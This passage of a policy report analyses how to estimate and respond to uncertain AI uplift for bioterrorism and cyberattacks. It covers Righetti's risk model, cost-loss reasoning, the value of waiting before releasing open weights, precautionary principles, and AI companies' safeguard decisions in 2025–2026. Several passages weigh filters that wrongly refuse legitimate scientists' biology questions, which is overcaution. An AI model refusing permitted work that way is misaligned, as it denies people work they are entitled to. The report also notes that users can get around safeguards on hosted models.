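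Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) were similarly concerned that uncertain biological data, differences between settings and the role of tacit knowledge make it harder to establish a credible baseline or track change from it.

Biology also lacks a test comparable to the simulated network. The researchers looked for one that current models have not already mastered, that outsiders have validated and that covers the whole process, but found none. The most important missing input is a set of expert estimates, with ranges, of how much AI helps at the physical and practical stages, which existing tests largely leave out.

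The researchers would use such estimates to set a threshold, for example a doubling of attackers' overall success rate at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. This rule would be cautious because it would take effect once the simulations gave a 10% chance that AI had at least doubled that rate.

The researchers also warn that multiplying the probabilities of each stage can make an attack look too unlikely if the model leaves out alternative ways to complete a stage. Suppose a beginner repairing an engine has a 50% chance of buying the right part and a 30% chance of salvaging one from an old machine. If these chances are independent, the beginner fails both ways 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7) and so gets the part 65% of the time. A model that included only buying would put the chance at 50%. The researchers don't settle how many alternatives real attackers have, which is a matter of judgement.

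### Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the nonprofit research group GovAI, gives numerical estimates for one narrow biological scenario. In this scenario, a lone attacker or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The report multiplies six quantities and rates the evidence for each.

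| Quantity | Main sources | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with relevant education and enough money | Education and wealth statistics | High |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | Expert estimates | Low |
| Share who could also overcome practical and security obstacles | Past plots and crimes, expert estimates | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Past cases, comparable violence, expert estimates | Low |
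| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Expert judgement | Low |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | Natural epidemics | High |

Where history offers few direct examples, Righetti used *reference classes*, sets of comparable events that are better documented. To estimate how many people would try, Righetti looked at past attempts to obtain biological weapons, mass shootings, suicides by airline pilots and plots to assassinate US presidents. The weapons cases suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with science or engineering degrees, while the assassination plots suggested about 0.1 per million people.

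Righetti also used answers from the July 2025 expert survey described in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Estimates of how many science graduates would try ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti gave these answers less weight than the reference classes, thinking some respondents had misread the question.

The headline result assumes that AI enables ten more science and engineering graduates in every hundred to complete a demanding laboratory task, and helps them write attack plans that specialists rate as satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

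Current evidence does not show that AI has met the laboratory condition. The Active Site trial used different tasks and participants, but its results imply a gain of at most about seven percentage points from mid-2025 models. The estimate is therefore a warning about what it would mean if a future trial showed that the condition had been met.

Righetti's 90% intervals for the annual chance are very wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. The death figures are medians, the middle results of the simulations. For a quantity with a small chance of being enormous, the average is much higher than the median. If the uncertainty has the lognormal shape that the published intervals suggest, the average increase would be around 50,000 deaths a year. A cost-benefit analysis would normally use the average, which depends heavily on the worst and least certain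 outcomes.

The number of people who would attempt an attack affects the result as much as any technical ability, because the terms are multiplied together. If only a tenth as many people would try, both annual probabilities fall to a tenth and the 12,000 additional deaths fall to 1,200. Righetti also assumes that easier access would tempt more people, doubling the share of those without biology doctorates who try. No benchmark or laboratory trial can test this assumption, and without it the model's central figures imply that the risk would rise about fourfold instead of sevenfold.

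Ability and willingness also reinforce each other. In Righetti's simulations, raising only science graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness, to one in a million, left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the six experts alone, the median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti's. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning, so their broad agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been.

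### If the rise is ten times too high

The July 2025 survey allows a simpler calculation. If the annual chance of an event that kills at least 100,000 people rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, the expected number of deaths rises by at least 1,200 a year (0.012 × 100,000). If the true increase in the chance is only a tenth of that estimate, the expected number rises by at least 120 a year.

These are minimums because the event could kill far more than 100,000 people.

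| Average deaths per event | Added deaths a year if the risk rises by 1.2 points | If it rises by 0.12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120,000 | 12,000 |

The estimate of harm multiplies the probability by the average number of deaths, so people who argue only about the probability leave out half of the calculation. A tenfold error in the probability can be cancelled by a tenfold error in the average number of deaths in the opposite direction, or become a hundredfold error if both are wrong in the same direction.

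A tenfold error does not necessarily change what a government should do. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, a figure that US officials use in cost-benefit analysis. At that rate, 1,200 deaths a year come to about $10.5 billion, and 120 come to about $1 billion. A safeguard that prevented all of these deaths for $500 million a year would be worth buying in either case, but one that cost $5 billion a year would be worth it only if the original estimate was right.

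### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI companies should adopt *risk thresholds*, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm rather than a model's capabilities. Other industries already use them. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

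Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, but call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Murray and colleagues have a more ambitious aim. They want to be able to say that if a model scores above a certain level, they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare that estimate directly with a legal limit.

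The more cautious approach ties each release decision to something a developer can test. But someone still has to choose the level of capability that counts as dangerous, using either the unreliable estimate of harm or an unstated guess.

There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, two scholars of nuclear terrorism, used similar models and reached very different conclusions. Comparing forecasts of rare attacks with past events also reveals little about how accurate the forecasts are.

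Survey estimates also depend on how researchers ask the question and combine the answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical safeguards. The 0.3% annual estimate from the July 2025 survey comes to about 1.5% over five years. The newer question was much broader, and its definition of catastrophe included $100 billion of financial loss, so a higher answer makes sense. But Saeri and colleagues also reported means, whereas the earlier survey reported medians. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

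Companies might also abuse risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate when a release depends on one. The estimate is the product of six uncertain terms, so halving each term would reduce it 64-fold, and every halved value might still look defensible.

The main reply is that refusing to estimate a risk does not avoid it. Koessler and colleagues write that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" whenever they decide to train or release a powerful model. A company that releases a model without an estimate, or a government that bans one, is still acting on an assumption about whether the risk is acceptable. Writing the estimate down lets other people challenge it. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a predicted tenfold increase that never appears in annual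 losses would prompt a review.

That reply is a convincing argument for making estimates, but it does not show that they are reliable. It is also stronger for cyber than for biology, because annual loss data can be used to correct a bad cyber model, while a wrong estimate in biology could go uncorrected for decades. Estimates in biology are more useful for identifying where people disagree. They may disagree, for example, about how many people would attempt an attack, which another laboratory trial would not settle.

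Comparisons between estimates are also more reliable than the estimates themselves. Righetti's intervals with and without AI overlap, but much of the uncertainty is common to both. If an epidemic would kill half as many people as Righetti assumes, expected deaths fall by half in both cases and AI still multiplies them by seven. The ratio can therefore help rank models or scenarios even when the estimates are badly wrong. But deciding how much to spend on a safeguard requires an estimate of how many deaths it would prevent, and the shared errors do not cancel in that estimate.

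## When is precaution justified before uplift has been shown?

A safeguard can be worth adopting before anyone has shown that a model helps attackers, as long as its burdens are small compared with the harm it might prevent. More burdensome safeguards need better evidence. Most people in the debate would accept both principles, but they disagree about how to apply them when the probabilities are partly guesses, better evidence is expected, and some decisions are irreversible.

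### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies taking precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, while the safeguard costs C whatever happens. The safeguard is therefore worth its cost when:

p > C / L

Suppose an AI company can spend $10 million a year on a filter that would prevent a loss of $1 billion. The filter costs 1% of the loss, so it is worth buying if the annual chance of the loss is above 1%. If the chance is 3%, the filter prevents an expected $30 million in losses a year, even though there is a 97% chance that the loss would not have happened that year without it. Someone who refuses to pay until the loss is more likely than not is using a threshold of 50% instead of 1%.

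Real filters miss some attacks and refuse some legitimate users. If e is the share of the expected loss that the filter prevents and R is the yearly cost of its mistaken refusals, the rule becomes:

p > (C + R) / (e × L)

Suppose the filter prevents half of the expected loss. Scientists ask the model 100 million legitimate biology questions a year, and the filter wrongly refuses 1% of them, wasting $30 of a scientist's time on each. R is then $30 million, and the threshold rises from 1% to 8%. Imperfect protection alone would have raised it to 2%, so the wrong refusals account for most of the increase. Halving the rate of wrong refusals would therefore strengthen the case for using the filter, even without new evidence about attackers.

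Both p and e are easy to overestimate. A filter on one model can prevent only the harm that model adds, so if the annual chance of an attack is 0.5% with the model and 0.4% without it, p should be 0.1%. The value of e depends on what else attackers can use. In the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, many attackers ran their tools on cheap open models, where no filter at a leading company could have stopped them.

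The rule also treats a $1 billion loss as exactly a thousand times worse than a $1 million loss. People who buy house insurance give large losses more weight than this, since they knowingly pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. A government that gives catastrophes similar extra weight should act at a lower probability than C/L.

But false alarms can raise the threshold. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate to the rule, the probability that people act on a warning. If this rate is fixed, the threshold stays at C/L, because low compliance reduces the costs and benefits of a warning in the same proportion. But if each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next one, an unnecessary warning both wastes a precaution and makes later warnings less useful. This matters much more for public warnings about AI, which depend on other people's cooperation,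 than for a filter that a company runs itself.

### What a null trial and a rising trend change

Suppose that a model that doubles novices' success in the laboratory adds two percentage points to the annual chance of the $1 billion loss, and that a model that doesn't help them adds nothing. Someone who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely should put p at 1%. The Active Site trial's result lowers the chance of a doubling to 29%, and p to about 0.6%.

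A safeguard added now will mostly protect against misuse of later models, so the forecaster also needs to estimate the chance that the next model doubles novices' success if the tested one did not.

| | Chance that the model doubles success | Annual chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model, before the trial | 50% | 1.0% |
| Tested model, after the trial | 29% | 0.6% |
| Next model, if a new doubling has a 10% chance | 36% | 0.7% |
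| Next model, if a new doubling has a 40% chance | 58% | 1.2% |

The case for the original filter, with its 1% threshold, is borderline before the trial and weak after it. Whether the filter is justified for the next model depends on whether the figure is 10% or 40%, and nobody has measured how uplift changes from one model to the next. Capability trends show that the figure is above zero but not how large it is, so two people can accept the same trial and the same trend and still disagree about the filter.

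Often neither kind of evidence changes the decision. When the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues learned the trial's result, their median estimate of the annual chance of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If such an outbreak costs $1 trillion, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk was worth $300 million a year before the result and $200 million after it. The trial should change the decision only for measures that cost between those two amounts. Either estimate justifies a measure that costs $20 million and rules out one that costs $2 billion.

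The rule can also work without a precise forecast. The middle half of those forecasters' first answers ranged widely, from 0.005% to 1%, but a measure that is worthwhile at any probability above 0.001% would be justified across that whole range. The disagreement matters when the threshold falls inside the range, as it would for a measure that needs a probability of at least 0.1%.

### The value of waiting

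A company or government can usually wait and learn more before deciding, whereas the analysis so far has only compared acting now with never acting. The option to wait changes the calculation if one of the choices is irreversible.

Economists have studied this kind of decision in nature conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A government can develop preserved land later, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has been developed. If the government expects to learn more, preservation is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests. The OECD calls this extra value *quasi-option value* and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

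Publishing a model's weights is a commitment of this kind. Suppose open release would bring $300 million in benefits, or $250 million if the developer waits a year. Assume also a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case open release would also cause $2 billion in harm.

| Decision | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +$300 million | −$1,700 million | +$100 million |
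| Wait a year, learn nothing, release | +$250 million | −$1,750 million | +$50 million |
| Wait a year, run a perfect trial, release only if safe | +$250 million | 0 | +$225 million |

Releasing now has a positive expected value of $100 million, so a developer that considered only "now or never" would release. Waiting for the trial is worth $225 million, more than twice as much. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two quantities that people often confuse. The quasi-option value is what the learning is worth once the developer has decided to wait, which is $175 million here (225 − 50). The Dixit-Pindyck option value, a related measure from investment theory, is the net gain from being able to wait. It is lower, at $125 million (225 − 100), because delay itself costs $50 million.

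Waiting for a trial is much less attractive if the trial is likely to miss a real effect. The Active Site trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling of the success rate. If the developer's trial were no better, it would miss 64% of dangerous models, and the expected value of waiting would fall from $225 million to about $113 million, barely better than releasing at once. Waiting for more evidence therefore makes sense only if somebody is collecting evidence that could change the decision.

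A developer that hosts its model can learn about the model's risks while people use it. Suppose the same model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, would do $100 million of harm in its first year as a hosted service before the developer found out and tightened access. The expected harm is $10 million, compared with $200 million for open release. The developer may therefore have enough evidence to justify hosting the model but not enough to justify publishing its weights.

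In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) are broadly sympathetic to open models but agree that releasing weights is irreversible. They list benefits that a delay would postpone. Scientists can repeat experiments on a model that no company can withdraw, hospitals can run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. They also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can get around the safeguards on hosted models too.

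The contrast between open and hosted models is not absolute. According to Bengio and colleagues, websites that distribute models can take down a dangerous one, which deters many casual users, but determined ones can find another copy. A developer can also release a model to progressively larger groups and look for problems before the final, irreversible step. Theft could turn a hosted model into an open one. Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, but research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

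Precautions can also be irreversible. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy, like its benefits, may be impossible to recover, as with equipment that has only one use. A company can quickly switch off a filter, but a government cannot easily dismantle a licensing agency or bring back a research group it has driven out of the field. Option value therefore favours flexible safeguards over permanent ones and is not a general argument for restriction.

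### Trials that arrive too late

One of the Active Site trial's authors wrote in an article for METR in February 2026 that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas the trial lasted eight weeks. Four new leading models came out while it was running. Benchmarks used to provide some reassurance without a trial, because a model that did worse than experts on biology tests was unlikely to be dangerous. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, so benchmarks can no longer provide that reassurance.

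The article proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, that would not delay any particular release. Each trial could include several models, since most of the cost is fixed and adding a model is easy once participants have been recruited. The results would show how far to trust the benchmarks that companies run between trials. If continuous evidence were needed, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as models came out.

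Finding people for uplift trials is harder than finding the money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million, far less than the $125 million gain from waiting in the example above. But the trial took the full attention of four staff for more than a year, and trials with expert teams would be even harder.

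The proposal covers only releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This reasoning fails for open weights, and for hosted models if the harm that could occur between two trials is too great to accept.

Even when trials run on a reliable schedule, there can be a long gap between a model's release and its result. Suppose a trial starts every six months, runs for two months and takes two more to analyse. A model released just after one trial begins would not enter the next for almost six months, so its result could arrive about ten months after release. If the company only then starts to build a filter, and that takes another six months, the model will have been available without one for about 16 months.

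The article separates the decision to start building a safeguard from the decision to switch it on. The filters that companies now use against chemical and biological misuse probably took months to develop. If a safeguard already exists when a trial finds uplift, it can be used at once. Suppose building one early wastes $10 million if it is never needed, and prevents $120 million in expected harm if the next trial shows that it is. Building early is then worthwhile if the chance of that trial result is above about 8%, since 0.08 × 120 is slightly more than 0.92 × 10. The threshold for switching the filter on is higher, because doing so also causes some legitimate requests to be refused.

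According to the article, using a filter early also lets developers correct its mistakes with customer feedback, so it would refuse fewer scientists by the time it mattered most. But a company might keep a bad filter running for years on the grounds that it is still being improved, while legitimate users continue to be refused. Deciding in advance which trial results would lead the company to tighten or loosen the safeguards would help prevent this, and the author recommends that companies think about such triggers.

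### Weak and strong precaution

The term *precautionary principle*, which many people would apply to all of this, covers several different rules. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations environment conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This is a weak version because it only removes an excuse for inaction and does not require any particular measure. The phrase "cost-effective" also allows a calculation like the cost-loss rule.

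Stronger versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners, calls for precaution even when cause and effect are not fully established, and requires people who want to carry out an activity to show that it is safe. Under this standard, an AI company would have to show that a model provides no uplift before releasing it.

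Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before release would block almost every capable model, whether or not it was dangerous. At success rates like Active Site's, a trial would need about 700 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, and more to rule out smaller effects. Even then, it would cover only one type of user and one route to harm. Defenders of this requirement can reply that people who create a risk should pay to investigate it, and that companies with billions in revenue can afford larger trials. That is a good argument for making companies fund the research, but they would still have just as many routes to harm to test.

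The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule that forbids any action that might cause serious harm also forbids the precaution. Suppose a biology filter prevents 120 expected deaths a year from attacks but slows vaccine research that would have saved 200 people. The rule forbids releasing the model without the filter, but it also forbids the filter. In practice, people avoid the contradiction by considering only one of the two risks, usually the more vivid one.

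Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends a narrower precautionary principle for risks with a catastrophic worst case. He argues that governments may take special measures against such risks even if nobody can reliably estimate their probability, much as people buy insurance, but that they should choose the least costly effective measures and count the harm those measures do. He also supports paying a premium to avoid irreversible losses, for reasons close to Arrow and Fisher's.

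This version suits biological misuse better than the alternatives. It allows action when the probability of harm is poorly known, as it still is after the Active Site result, and it rules out measures whose burdens would outweigh their plausible benefits. Its weakness is that a terrible enough scenario can seem to justify almost any measure. Someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to count, and that again requires a judgment about probability.

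### How much evidence should governments demand?

The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues also starts from the *evidence dilemma*, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. They add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, a more specific worry than wasted money because governments rarely repeal safety rules. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel stressed the danger of waiting, warning that clear evidence may arrive too late to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The two statements are not independent, since Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the panel.

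Kapoor and colleagues propose to discipline the argument with a marginal-risk standard. Anyone who claims that open models are dangerous should work through six steps:

1. Name the threat and the attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

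Of seven published studies of misuse checked against these steps, six were incomplete. The strongest reason for the standard is that it stops governments from paying for restrictions that achieve nothing. If a model only repeats what an attacker can read on Wikipedia, p in the cost-loss rule is zero and no safeguard on the model is worth buying.

Applying the standard can also reveal real danger. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because harm had already occurred and defences were poor. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, and knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models. By autumn 2026, attackers were running automated hacking tools on cheap open models. The earlier judgement may have been right at the time, and one of the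 paper's stated assumptions was that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. But if a model's weights are released because of such a judgement, they remain public even after it no longer holds.

Some people turn this method of analysis into a rule for decisions. The investor Martin Casado has argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, write that their framework cannot settle a release decision because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. They also write that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Under the cost-loss rule, a risk's probability is not zero just because the risk is poorly understood.

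A second group wants governments to produce the missing evidence. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies "highly committal" policy. Many of the same researchers later set out measures that require less commitment. Governments would encourage companies to have outsiders test models before release, and would require companies to publish more about their safety practices. Governments would also collect reports of harm, protect independent researchers from legal threats, and agree in advance which evidence should lead to which response. That way, people could agree on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about when it will appear.

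These measures are attractive because they are less burdensome than a ban and useful whichever side is right. In the open-weights example, they improve the trial. But the information they produce has value only if somebody can still act on it. If a reporting system takes a year after release to reveal that an open model is dangerous, even good evidence comes too late to withdraw the model, though it may still help people prepare for attacks.

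Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are suspicious of the demand for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argue that the available evidence is biased because companies decide what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and the industry that would be regulated funds much of the research. Evidence also tends to look reassuring until the first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986. That record is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28% per mission.

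Casper and colleagues also cite tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which spent years calling for more research while the damage continued. They print a plea for "reasonably positive evidence" from a 1965 hearing on tobacco beside a 2024 letter opposing an AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not list. A note added later acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.

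The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning about motives, but a company with a financial interest in delay can still be right that the evidence is weak. The evidence on AI misuse is also weaker than the evidence on smoking was. By 1965, researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer in large studies of actual deaths, whereas the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift found no significant effect. The examples also include only warnings that turned out to be right. To judge how far to trust a warning that lacks good evidence, we would need to count the warnings that turned out to be wrong as well.

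The two groups disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues want regulation to aim first at finding and studying risks, and they set out 15 goals for doing so. They mainly object to requiring strong evidence for rules meant to gather evidence. The cost-loss rule supports this objection, because a disclosure requirement costs little and so even a small probability of harm can justify it. The two groups disagree mainly about costly restrictions on models whose danger is still unproven.

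### Restricting models or preparing for attacks

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which models exist and who can use them becomes less feasible as more developers become able to build them, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. They urge more attention to reducing the harm once a capability has spread.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the marginal-risk framework, developed this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands is a fragile policy, because one leak or one new developer defeats it, and that it concentrates power in the companies that hold the models. They prefer defences that work no matter who has the technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports a higher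 bar for extraordinary measures with the example of nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, whereas a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy.

The best argument for resilience comes from the cost-loss rule. Suppose the annual chance of an outbreak that costs $100 billion is 0.3%, of which AI accounts for 0.1 percentage points. A filter that removes half of the AI-related risk prevents $50 million of expected loss a year. A disease-detection network that halves the damage from these outbreaks prevents $150 million, and would still prevent $100 million if AI added no risk. The network's value depends much less on whether uplift is real, so a government can justify it before that question is settled.

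Bengio and colleagues group resilience measures by what they do. For biological attacks, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders to make an attack harder to carry out. Detection networks and quarantine limit its spread, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics help with recovery, and stronger international rules reduce the danger of the next attack. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against AI-related risks. The e in the formula is therefore uncertain for resilience as well as for filters, and the 50% in the example is an assumption. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it.

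Resilience is harder to build against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. An organisation can install a software update overnight, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, produce and distribute. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. If so, resilience cannot fully replace limits on access, at least until the defences are in place.

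In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that the world cannot stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and that a serious attempt would require authoritarian controls. But capabilities take time to spread. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and wide access to it an "adaptation buffer", and argues that society should use it to build defences. Temporary limits on a new model can fit this approach if they give defenders a head start, and they burden legitimate users less than permanent limits.

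The buffer may be short. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Suppose the lead is ten months for some dangerous skill. The Active Site trial took about eight months from its start to its published results, so a government that waited for a similar trial would have about two months left to prepare. That is not enough time to stockpile a vaccine or pass a law on DNA screening. Work on any defence that takes longer to build than the buffer lasts has to begin before the capability appears, based on a forecast.

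## What have AI companies and governments done when uplift was uncertain?

Leading AI companies have strengthened safeguards against biological misuse without first establishing that their models help attackers. Governments have mostly required companies to assess and report risks, and have left release decisions to the companies. Forecasts have affected how often companies test models and how early they prepare, but judgements about existing models have usually determined which safeguards companies use.

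### How companies tried to get advance warning

Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company would test its models again whenever *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The policy also set a *safety buffer*, a margin between the level at which the company would act and the level it believed to be dangerous. For this buffer, Anthropic aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model.

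Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and a sixfold buffer means the tests start to give warnings at 100. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase might test at 99 units, see no warning, and test again at 396, when the model is still a third below the dangerous level. With a threefold buffer, warnings would start at 200 units, and a developer that tested at 199 would not test again until 796, when the model would already be well past the dangerous level. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the testing interval.

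Even a sixfold buffer can leave little time. In the example, effective compute needs to grow only another 1.5-fold after the late warning. That would take about 7 to 12 weeks at the rates implied by Amodei's 2023 testimony, 6- to 20-fold a year. The filters companies now use probably took months to develop. The buffer also works only if ability rises fairly predictably with effective compute, and a new training method can disrupt that relationship.

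Other companies chose different testing intervals. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase, and after every three months of further work on an existing model.

Google DeepMind's framework also sets an alert threshold below each of its *critical capability levels*, the levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model at the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next tests, so the company tests more often and speeds up its work on safeguards.

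A rule about the burden of proof has had more effect than any of these. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as if a model had crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. An imprecise result therefore counted in favour of safeguards. The Active Site trial, for example, would not have met that standard, because its main outcome was consistent with models more than doubling novices' success rate.

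Anthropic has since replaced much of this system. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current on 2 December. The company now has to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, a standard that depends on judgement rather than a fixed multiple of compute. Anthropic also explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. That makes the policy easier to adapt to new training methods, but harder for outsiders to predict or check.

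### Three decisions in 2025

Anthropic first applied its burden-of-proof rule to biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days earlier, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before Claude Opus 4, all of Anthropic's models had needed only the second level.

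Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help that ASL-3 was meant to address. It did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. The evidence included expert probing, long written virology tasks, questions about biological weapons, and the planning exercise in which participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it.

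The ASL-3 safeguards included filters on dangerous biological and chemical requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who found ways around the filters, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. On the same day, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without these safeguards.

The Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, later found no significant improvement in its main outcome. That does not make Anthropic's decision a mistake, because the company had to decide before the trial began and the result did not rule out a risk large enough to matter. But the trial shows that a high score on a written plan was weak evidence of practical danger.

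On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which means it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and called the decision precautionary. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations and could ban users who tried to misuse it.

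Before this decision, OpenAI had forecast in April that its models would soon reach the threshold. In June, it said publicly that it did not want to wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were sufficient. The forecast gave OpenAI time to build the safeguards, and the company then considered its uncertainty about ChatGPT agent enough reason to use them.

In spring 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In August, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind took precautions while it continued to study how much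 practical help the model could give.

All three companies acted before Active Site published its results. Their evidence came mostly from written work and expert judgement, so they relied on assumptions about how far it applied in the laboratory.

### Applying safeguards without settling the question

Anthropic's approach to known weapons changed again in 2026. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. In April, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold. It still applied strong filters and access controls because the model could give specific, useful information and might save even experts substantial time.

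By June, treating models as CB-1 had become Anthropic's default. It wrote that it would treat Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, partly because it had not been able to rule out CB-1 for weaker models. In September it took the same approach to Mythos 5.1, which it described as more capable than models it had already "conservatively treated" as CB-1.

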